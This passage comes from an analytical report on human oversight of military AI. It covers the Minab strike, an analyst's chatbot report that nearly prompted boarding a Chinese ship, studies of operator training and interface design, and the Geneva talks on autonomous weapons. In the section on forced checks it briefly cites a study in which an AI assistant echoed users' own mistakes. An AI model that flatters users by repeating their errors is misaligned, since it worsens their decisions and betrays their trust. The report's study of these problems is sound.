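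It is still unknown how common any of this was. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written for the London defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. It is well established that the army used AI to recommend targets, because the army itself announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets. The evidence that checks became looser is fairly good, because several people described this to different journalists. The evidence that approval normally took 20 seconds is much weaker.

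### Minab: an old record in a fast system

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that it killed more than 150 people, mostly children. He describes outdated data in the targeting system as the likely cause and Maven's part as an open question. No public account shows what the software displayed about the school, who looked at that information, or whether anyone had a recent picture of the school.

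The school was one of 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating relays. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent checking the school. Planners can prepare a target list weeks or years before a war starts. If they did so here, they may have had plenty of time to examine each target when they first added it. The danger would be that nobody checked the target again before the attack.

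An old record creates a different problem from the ones in most experiments. An analyst who compares Maven's recommendation with the database behind it will find that they match, because both contain the same mistake. Even an alert, sceptical analyst who was willing to refuse would approve the strike. To catch the error, the analyst would need a source that did not depend on the old record, such as a new satellite image or a person who knew the town. If a fresh check took ten minutes per target, 20 analysts could have checked all 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. It is not publicly known whether the military made such checks.

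For this reason, Minab is not yet evidence of automation bias. It would be if an operator had ignored a recent image of a playground because the software still listed a military site. If nobody had such an image, the operators lacked the capability to notice the error. If somebody had asked for one and a commander had refused to wait, the cause would be the commander's willingness to accept the risk. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Minab may well support their view, but the public evidence does not show what the person who approved the strike knew.

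Palantir has since upgraded Maven, which according to Keating should make the system review its intelligence again before it recommends a target. This could help if the database already holds newer information that the software had failed to use. If it holds nothing newer, a second review will give the same answer. The change could even make matters worse if operators assume the software has checked for old data and stop checking themselves. A visible date on each piece of evidence would at least help them see when to be suspicious. The upgrade suggests that Palantir considered stale intelligence a problem, but it does not prove that stale intelligence caused the strike.

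### The Chinese ship: a guess that looked like intelligence

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. Intelligence from an analyst's chatbot had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off. According to CNN's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence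 Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, discovered the chatbot's part in it, and called off the boarding.

The analyst had a much better chance of spotting the mistake than the officers who planned the boarding. The analyst knew that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion and could presumably have checked it against the original material. The officers saw a report in the usual format, with apparently no sign of how the analyst had produced it, so they had little reason to treat it with the caution they might have applied to a chatbot. The Israeli commanders who did not know which findings came from an algorithm had a similar problem. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made a doubtful answer look like ordinary intelligence work.

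Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is a reasonable reading of the analyst's behavior, since officials later overturned the claim by examining the intelligence behind it. But Keating also notes that we don't know exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the officials found the error. The analyst may have ignored an obvious contradiction, or may have checked and missed a subtle one. The term is a poor description of the officers who received the report, because they did not know they were relying on a machine.

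Bad intelligence existed before AI. 环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites social media users who thought the US military was blaming AI for its own old weaknesses. It mentions the false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford, partly agrees. She told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question their data or pass on their doubts, but she thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. The sequence Schuler describes fits Schneider's explanation, though one incident cannot show whether false reports have become more common.

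All these accounts rely on CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm one another. CNN had four anonymous sources. Two described the preparations to board, and two mentioned aircraft in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's own judgement, since nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

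If the account is accurate, this is also a case in which human review worked. Officials went back to the evidence, found the error, and were willing to stop an operation already under way, although the check came very late. According to Schuler's summary, the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so a similar report sent to another headquarters might not receive the same scrutiny.

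### Why failures dominate the record

Mistakes that cause harm attract attention, but when an analyst deletes a false label from a picture of a truck, there is nothing to investigate. Suppose that operators receive 1,000 wrong recommendations, reject 900 and approve 100. If every wrong approval becomes public but only one rejection in 100 does, the public will hear about 100 failures and nine successes. Operators will seem to approve 92 per cent of wrong recommendations, when they actually approve 10 per cent.

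The successes that do become known tend to be extraordinary. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov is famous because alerting them might have led to nuclear war. The Chinese ship became news for a similar reason. If the chatbot had misidentified a cargo of spare parts on a fishing boat, people outside the headquarters would probably not have learned of the correction.

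Many failures also remain hidden. If soldiers kill a man whom the software wrongly marked as a fighter, they may go on counting him as one. A strike based on an old record might hit an empty warehouse and never prompt an inquiry. Case reports can therefore exaggerate how often operators fail and still miss most of the failures. They also over-represent failures with certain kinds of victims, since the deaths of children in a school are much harder to explain away than the death of a man of fighting age.

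Hindsight also distorts investigators' judgment. They know the aircraft was an airliner, so an officer's failure to glance at a console looks inexcusable. Nobody would have asked whether he looked if the aircraft had been a fighter.

### Why the cases look worse than the experiments

The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* and the West Point cadets were wary of AI advice, whereas reports from Gaza and Iran seem to show much more deference. Scale explains some of the difference. The cadets accepted wrong advice only 8 per cent of the time, which is good by experimental standards. But reviewers with the same error rate would still approve about 300 names from a list with 3,700 wrong ones, which would be disastrous for those people and their families. The cadets were comparing aircraft wings, so the error rate may be much higher for judgements about who is a fighter.

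Participants in the experiments also knew whether the advice came from a machine, but the readers in the Chinese ship case and the senior commanders who received the Israeli reports apparently did not. An officer who distrusts AI cannot apply that distrust to a paragraph that looks like a colleague's work. The preference for human intelligence found in the Israeli experiments could then increase the danger, because the officer would trust a machine's error more if it seemed to come from a person.

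The experiments also let people choose freely, while the soldiers who used Lavender worked under rules that reportedly required less and less corroboration. A sceptical soldier might have approved the same names as a trusting one, so the approvals reflect what commanders demanded at least as much as what the soldiers thought of the software.

The officers of the Vincennes trusted colleagues they knew over numbers on a screen, much as the Israeli participants preferred human sources, so the case fits the experiments better than its reputation suggests. Investigators could discover whom the officers trusted only because the tapes preserved what the screens had shown. A similar record from a targeting system would include the evidence displayed, the files the operator opened and the time before approval. It would help investigators tell whether the operator trusted the machine, had no time to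 question it or had orders not to. No such record is public for Lavender, Minab or the Chinese ship.

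## Studies of training, interface design and unit rules

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it, while in the strong form they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Training or a better interface might correct the weak form, but the strong form is more likely to respond to a change in what the unit rewards and punishes.

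Researchers have mostly tested changes to the interface, usually with civilian participants. There is less evidence on training, and it suggests that knowledge of the subject matter helps more than knowledge of AI. Work on unit rules consists mainly of case studies and recommendations.

### What US forces taught in 2026

The US Marine Corps has the clearest requirement. Its order *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) gave all active-duty and reserve Marines until 31 December 2026 to finish a one-time online course of about 45 minutes. New Marines have 12 months after entry-level training. The course emphasises awareness over technical expertise. Its stated goal is to make Marines want to keep experimenting with AI tools, with the risks in mind, so that they can work faster. Completion records will show how many Marines took the course, but not whether it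 made them better at rejecting bad AI advice.

The Pentagon as a whole was still developing baseline AI training in December. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, reports that a training board was working on requirements that an official called "very basic". Use was far ahead of training. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots, had more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), though that figure doesn't show how many had taken a course. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to use AI daily. The department offers free training sessions designed to build confidence in using AI. More confidence might help people who reject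 every suggestion but harm those who already accept too many.

Training on Maven is closer to the operator's job. In early 2026, instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army). The official in charge said the Army was fielding the system so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. In June, instructors gave twelve soldiers a week of accelerated courses because the soldiers' unit had no immediate access to Maven before deploying, according to *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (DVIDS).

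Other courses teach soldiers to build data displays and tools in Maven. The 10th Mountain Division created a five-day course because the Army had too few trained builders, and 33 people took the first one, according to DVIDS's *Building the Builders*. Instructors from 11 training centres attended a similar course in May, according to the U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*. Each figure covers a single course, so neither shows how many people the Army has trained in total. Building a display is also a different skill from noticing that a recommendation is wrong.

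An elective at the Army's staff college focuses more on failure. In the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, an instructor compares AI to a rifle, which soldiers must understand well enough to deal with a malfunction. The aim is sensible, but a wrong label from an AI system can be harder to notice than a jammed rifle because it can look exactly like a right one.

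### Which kind of training reduces errors?

The best evidence suggests that people who know the subject are better at resisting wrong automated advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy in reading heart traces from about 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows, and from 86 to 27 per cent among other physicians. In another, with 210 nurses and physicians, those who had trained in wound care were less likely to accept a false recommendation about a wound. Specialists may differ from other staff in more than their training, so these comparisons do not prove that a training course would have the same effect.

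An experiment by Dikmen and Burns, also in the review, gives more direct evidence because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves. They had 40 students evaluate loans with an AI's help, and those who received information about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. For a targeting analyst, the equivalent would be learning what launchers and farm trucks look like from above, rather than how a neural network works.

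The case for general AI literacy is weaker. Romeo and Conti conclude that it leads to more appropriate reliance, but they base this largely on Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, which measured exposure to AI more than understanding. The West Point cadets made fewer errors than civilians, but that study did not test a course either. In a more encouraging experiment, 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, and those who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. A 45-minute course could have some of this effect if Marines still remembered the warning when they met a bad recommendation months later.

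A general course cannot cover the faults of a particular weapon. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) illustrates this with the fictional case of a soldier flying an armed drone that can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the signal. The drone's software cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones, because both sides use similar equipment, and dust clouds may confuse it. The soldier has to know this before she enables the autonomous mode, because she cannot call off the attack once the signal is lost. She also needs to know whether the drone will search for another target if it loses the first.

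This knowledge can go out of date with a software update, so the agency's working group wants operators to retrain as the system changes. The Boeing 737 Max shows what can happen otherwise. In their CSET study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added flight-control software without communicating the change well to pilots. Pilots responded to the software's failures in ways Boeing had not assumed, and two crashes killed 346 people. Simulators can make retraining cheaper, but a specialist quoted in the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning integrates virtual drone training into OSUT program of instruction* considers live flight vital to certifying a drone operator.

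Trainers could also plant errors, so that operators practise on a system that sometimes fails. The closest experiment in Romeo and Conti's review varied whether 116 people saw an AI's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. A course made up mostly of failures might therefore teach operators to ignore good warnings. Trainees would also need to see the system working well, and to learn under which conditions it works and under which it fails.

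The planted errors should include targets that the software failed to flag, because in another set of experiments in the review, people had more difficulty noticing what an AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. Feedback alone may not be enough, because 160 students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles did not benefit from feedback meant to calibrate their trust.

### Explanations and confidence scores

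Romeo and Conti found that explanations of a system's advice often made the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In theory, an explanation should let users see when the reasons for the advice are bad, but users can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is sound.

Both simple and demanding explanations can cause this problem. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, complex explanations made the information harder to process. Heatmaps, which highlight the part of an image that influenced the AI, helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to overdiagnose, probably because they looked at the highlighted area and neglected the rest. An analyst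 could likewise focus on a truck marked with a yellow box and neglect the rest of the image.

An AI's written reasoning may also cancel some of the benefit of expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time and lay participants about 76 per cent. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

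Explanations can still help, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research showing that they prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A button that opens the original video beside a picture of a real launcher would make checking easier, whereas a paragraph about why the truck resembles a launcher might not. The source data shown to Israeli personnel may or may not have made checking easier.

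A confidence score is a shorter kind of explanation, and it is only useful if it is accurate where the unit is operating. Suppose the software identifies 100 vehicles as launchers, each with 90 per cent confidence, in a region unlike its training data, and only 60 of them are launchers. An analyst who relies on the score will expect 10 errors when there are 40.

Confidence scores can also determine which cases people review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the scores did identify difficult items. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, although people did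 no worse on the items the model got wrong and gained about 10 points on average across all 122. Another design hid the model's answers and asked people to solve parts of the problem. It showed less sign of overreliance, but on items the model got right, people scored 25.1 points lower than when they saw the two answers.

### Answering first and other forced checks

An interface can also force people to think before they accept advice. In an experiment with 199 people choosing substitutes for ingredients, some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to request it, and some had to wait for it. According to Romeo and Conti, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations or displays of uncertainty did, and performance was similar when the advice was right. This is about the best result for any interface change. But participants preferred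 the less demanding designs, so a commander who chose software based on operators' preferences could pick the worse version.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer has had more mixed results in medicine. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy but made its errors more influential. When doctors answered first, some stuck to their own view too firmly, while others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them. Holbrook's volunteers also answered first, but still often deferred to the robot's random advice.

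A chatbot that sees an operator's first answer can repeat the mistakes in it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), users ranked items for a survival task and then consulted an AI assistant. When the assistant repeated more of a user's mistakes, its advice and the user's final ranking were worse. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore record a first view where the chatbot cannot read it.

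*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests some remedies that require much less effort, including extra clicks, disclaimers and statements of the system's limits. These slow people down slightly, but an operator with a long queue may soon click through without reading them. Tesla's experience is a reason for caution. Kahn and colleagues report that in December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and checks on drivers' attention. Four months later, US regulators opened a new investigation that covered the update.

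A better check would require the operator to report something they can know only by looking, such as the date of the latest image or what stands next to the vehicle. The screen should also show each piece of evidence separately. In the recruitment experiment, dashboards that combined everything into one score made people check less, although their decisions were no worse.

### Reducing one error can increase the other

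A remedy for automation bias may leave algorithm aversion unchanged or make it worse. As in the theory section, r is the chance that an operator follows right advice, and w is the chance that an operator follows wrong advice. Suppose a course on AI failures cuts w from 0.30 to 0.15 but also makes operators warier of good advice, cutting r from 0.90 to 0.70. The table shows the effect if the machine is right in 80 per cent of disagreements, with a wrongful strike again weighted at 20 and a missed target at 1.

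| | Average cost before the course | Average cost after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's answer is "target" | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| Machine's answer is "not a target" | 1.66 | 4.83 |

After the course, operators follow wrong advice half as often, which protects people whom the software wrongly labels as targets. But the harm nearly triples when the software correctly advises against an attack, because operators override it more often. A test that counted only how often trainees accepted wrong advice would make the course look like a success in both rows.

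This risk seems real, judging by the experiment in which people saw an AI's weaknesses first. The forcing designs seem safer because they reduced reliance on wrong advice with no apparent loss when the advice was right. Armed forces would need to measure how often trainees follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice before deciding that a course works. The tests would need to include cases in which the software advises holding fire.

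### Similar machines under different rules

The theory section contrasted the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS. The table sets out Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two and adds what each service told crews about acting when time is short.

| | Patriot, US Army | AEGIS, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Can identify aircraft and fire automatically, with a human able to stop it | Much the same |
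| Usual practice | Automatic engagement is the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each contact |
| Training | Critics described rote drills | A manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty |
| When time is short | Guidance warned of very little time to decide on ballistic missiles | The manual told crews to assume that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy |

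The technology did not force either service to adopt its rules, though the type of threat may have influenced their choice. A crew facing a ballistic missile has less time to consult colleagues than a crew watching a slow aircraft.

The Navy's instructions gave less protection against mistaken shots than their scepticism about the equipment suggests. A crew that doubted its equipment needed another way to identify an aircraft, and the manual recommended sending friendly aircraft to look. If there was no time for that, the crew had to treat the unidentified aircraft as hostile. A crew that distrusted the machine could therefore fire at the same aircraft as a crew that believed a false alarm.

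The contrast in training is also less clear. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. Its instruction that sailors train until their actions became "almost second nature" also sounds rather like the drilling that critics disliked in the Army. The two services differed more clearly in the number of qualified people involved in each identification.

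### Certification, limits and second reviewers

CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam for their role, and that their units undergo regular certification. Commanders would set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision-support system. A responsible AI officer in each unit would record errors and report them to a higher authority. These proposals borrow from existing military safety programmes, but no trial shows how much they would reduce mistakes with AI. The effect of certification would depend on whether the exam tests operators' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, or only their knowledge of how machine learning works.

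Software can enforce some limits on use. Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus airliners, in which the computer stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing airliners, in which it warns pilots but lets them override it. An Airbus-style limit could keep a drone's autonomous mode off near friendly troops. In the European Defence Agency's case, the soldier has to keep it off herself while flying over her own side. An automatic limit would still work if she were exhausted, but it would need the positions of the drone and the troops, and jamming can disrupt navigation.

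Second reviewers help most when they work independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, 12 per cent get through. If both consult the same outdated record, the second reviewer may catch nothing. Double review also leaves less time for each check. The six reviewers in the theory section had 4.8 minutes for each of 600 daily recommendations, and would have 2.4 minutes per check if two of them reviewed each one separately.

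CSET's five proposals do not include protection for operators who refuse a recommendation. Such protection is harder to design than an exam and would mainly help with the strong form of automation bias. Reminding operators of their responsibility may not do much, since emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how carefully people checked in the recruitment experiment. A unit could let operators pause a strike without permission and stop counting refusals against them in performance reports. It should still review refusals as well as approvals, because unconditional protection would also cover people who routinely ignored correct warnings.

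### Operators as animal handlers

Wood (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, arguing that people who use opaque or autonomous military AI should work like the handlers of combat dogs. A handler does not need to know exactly why a dog behaves as it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. An AI handler would take part in the system's training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system. The same person would use it in the field and then help find and correct its faults.

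Having operators try to break the system has the most support, because it resembles the experiment in which people made fewer errors if they saw an AI's weaknesses first. It would also carry the same risk of making operators undervalue the system. There is also some reason to keep operators with one system. Romeo and Conti cite a study in which people tended to carry trust over from one AI to another more than from one human teammate to another. An operator who moved from a good system to a worse one might therefore trust the new one too much.

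Handlers might not develop reliable instincts, because a targeting analyst may never learn whether a label was right, while a dog handler usually sees at once what the dog has done. Years of use without that feedback could make the analyst more confident but no better at spotting errors. A software update can also suddenly change how a system behaves, which is why Wood would involve handlers in retraining.

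Wood recognises that the analogy has limits. One AI model can run on many weapons at once, so a fault that a handler finds in one weapon may affect them all. Handlers could also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software rather than the vehicle, so that losing the vehicle would matter less. He describes the approach as a sketch that needs further work with the military.

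The model suits a drone team better than it suits Maven, which has too many users for most to take part in its development. The model also makes the handler responsible for what the system does and for stopping a strike that seems too dangerous. That is fair only if the handler can refuse without punishment and has time to judge. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) prefer to see the operator as a commander who states the aim and the limits and lets the machine work out the details. This could suit someone directing many robots, but it depends on trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues think machines can meet only some of the principles behind this style of command.

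### When there is no time to use the training

Training helps under time pressure if it makes the check faster. The West Point cadets saw each aircraft only briefly, but they could compare its shape with what they had learned. A trained analyst might recognise irrigation pipes just as quickly.

Training helps much less when the operator has to fetch evidence. If a proper check takes ten minutes and training shortens it to eight, an operator with 90 seconds still has to decide without it, even though they may know exactly which sensor to consult. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, 40 people gave their own answer before seeing an AI's suggestion. Those with less time for the final decision were influenced more by the AI, while more time to study the problem beforehand made people more willing to trust their own judgment. The effect was weaker for spatial reasoning than for estimating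 quantities, so time pressure seems to matter less for some kinds of task.

People have to make most of the useful judgments before a Patriot crew faces a missile or a drone loses its signal. The European Defence Agency calls this a "human-before-the-loop approach", in which people settle the rules of engagement and the drone's response to a lost signal before the mission. Training can help them choose those rules well, but even a well-trained soldier cannot stop the drone after the video has cut out.

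## Agreements between states that mention operators

Since 2023, governments have made promises to one another about how their armed forces train operators and write rules. The most direct promise is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched that year. Negotiators in Geneva have drafted more detailed provisions for autonomous weapons, but none of these texts is a treaty.

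### The 2023 declaration

The declaration's provision on personnel applies to people "who use or approve the use of" military AI, so it covers the analyst who confirms a label and the commander who orders the strike. Under the provision, states should train them to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", make suitable judgements in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

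The provision applies to decision-support systems and chatbots as well as to weapons. But each state can decide what "sufficiently" means, because the provision sets no minimum course length and requires no exam. The US Marine Corps could cite its 45-minute online course, although nobody has shown that the course helps Marines reject bad advice. Operators also need to know both the system and the subject. The provision concerns knowledge of the system, whereas the best evidence on training favours knowledge of the subject.

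Two other provisions affect what training can achieve. Under them, states should give each military AI system "explicit, well-defined uses" and test it within those uses. A general chatbot does not fit these provisions well. If nobody has measured how often it misreads a ship's manifest, instructors cannot teach an analyst how far to trust it on that task.

Nobody outside a government checks whether it keeps these promises. Endorsing states agree to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each state decides which information is appropriate.

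Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. A year later, the State Department's list had grown to 58, without China or Russia. The current US position is less clear. At talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the Trump administration still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and the declaration is a voluntary norm. But the administration had declined to sign another voluntary text on military AI that February, so its general preference is weak evidence of how seriously it takes the declaration.

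### What the Geneva draft asked of operators

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapon systems, leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

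GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The draft did not require a person to approve each attack. People would do most of this work before activating the weapon, when they still have time to think.

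Three provisions dealt more directly with operators. The first called for realistic testing, and for the chain of command and "human operators" to receive guidance and training so that they would understand what the weapon could and could not do. The second called for "understandable human-machine interfaces". Under the third, states were to "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

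The draft did not specify the measures. A design that makes operators give their own answer before they see the machine's advice would count, but a disclaimer that operators dismiss without reading might count too. An interface can also be easy to understand without helping anyone find a mistake, as when a clear yellow box labelled "rocket launcher" surrounds a farm truck. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, commenting on the draft, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. That is a fair description of cases where the person making the final decision always agrees with the machine.

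The draft also said that states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for how they use these weapons, but only that states "should" provide the interfaces, guidance and training. Under a literal reading, a state could punish an operator for a bad attack more readily than anyone could fault the state for failing to prepare that operator. The recruitment experiment in the section on training suggests that accountability may also do little to prevent operators' errors.

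### The argument over human control

The United States objected to the word "control", and in March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). US officials argued that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard could not suit every weapon. For example, a system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a munition circling over a city.

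The argument against a single standard is sound, but "good faith" is a weak test of an operator, because an analyst who honestly believes a false label passes it. "Care" is a stricter test, though it is unclear how much care an operator can take with a long queue and no access to the original video. The Lieber Institute article makes a similar criticism, using the account of 20-second approvals in Gaza. It presents that account as more firmly established than the conflicting reports allow, but its warning that flexible standards can reduce oversight to a formality does not depend on the exact approval time.

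At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the Chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a timer or a geographical limit built into the weapon could count as control. Israel welcomed the change, according to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that the old phrase could suggest continuous supervision, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. The British delegate likewise described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that a state might need.

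Delegates also discussed a clause under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore said this was impossible in air defence, because a threat may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Its delegate was right about the limits of human reaction, as the Patriot cases suggest, but those limits are also a reason to demand more of the people who choose the weapon's settings beforehand.

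Bangladesh's delegate worried that indirect control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. It therefore wanted the limits on targets, time and area to be compulsory. Canada thought that the measures should depend on the circumstances and that states were not obliged to apply all of them together.

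### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus, with a formal date of 4 September. The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

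Explanations often make people accept a machine's advice without helping them judge it, so losing "explainability" may matter less to operators than it seems. Losing "predictability" is more serious because an operator who must decide in advance where a weapon may attack needs to know how it will behave there. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the July draft, had described adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control.

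The Chair also softened the provision on understanding. In a United Nations transcript from the day before the session was due to end, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new text would ensure that a system "can be understood". A thorough manual could meet that standard even if no operator had read it. The change reflects what a government can realistically guarantee, but it requires only that information be available, whether or not operators know it. With "predictability" also removed, the text relies heavily on judgement before activation but requires less of the understanding and predictability on which that judgement depends.

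The line on automation bias may have survived, but the evidence is weak. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and Armenia was still praising the draft's safeguards on bias the day before the session was due to end. However, Armenia may have meant bias in data, which the draft dealt with separately.

The report covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It does not deal with most of the software that operators use, and seems to leave out a tool such as Maven when a person approves each target. But the boundary is uncertain. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, points out that the definition depends on what a combination of components can do together. An analytical tool that can pass targets to an autonomous weapon might therefore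 count as part of the weapon system, even if it mostly does other work.

The Chair's explanation, in the United Nations transcript of a meeting hours before adoption, supports a broad reading of the definition. He said that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. On that view, the definition might cover a Patriot battery even when its crew has chosen the manual mode. But he distinguished between a category of targets, from which the weapon chooses, and a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves. The definition may therefore exclude a drone whose pilot picks one vehicle before jamming cuts the link, even though the pilot can no longer correct a mistake.

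Governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. Turkey stated for the record at the same meeting that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that each state should decide its own forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at that preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Readers can therefore infer little from the agreed wording about how two armies would supervise the same weapon.

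### No decision on a treaty before 2028

The convention's parties met for their Review Conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Despite this majority, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST, a legal news service.

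The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. Governments will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is finished. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots thought the decision delayed necessary prohibitions.

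The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's task has changed from listing elements to writing an instrument. But an operator who starts work in 2027 will gain no new international protection from it. The existing law of war still applies, including the duties to verify targets and take precautions.

The next draft could also make the operator's task easier by narrowing what the weapon may attack. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, as earlier versions of the text did. A tank is usually still a military target an hour later, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon, and an operator with an old picture could attack it by mistake. The limit would prevent some of these mistakes even if the operator was tired or badly trained, though it would not help the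 operator tell apart two armies that use the same tanks.

### Summits, the General Assembly and nuclear weapons

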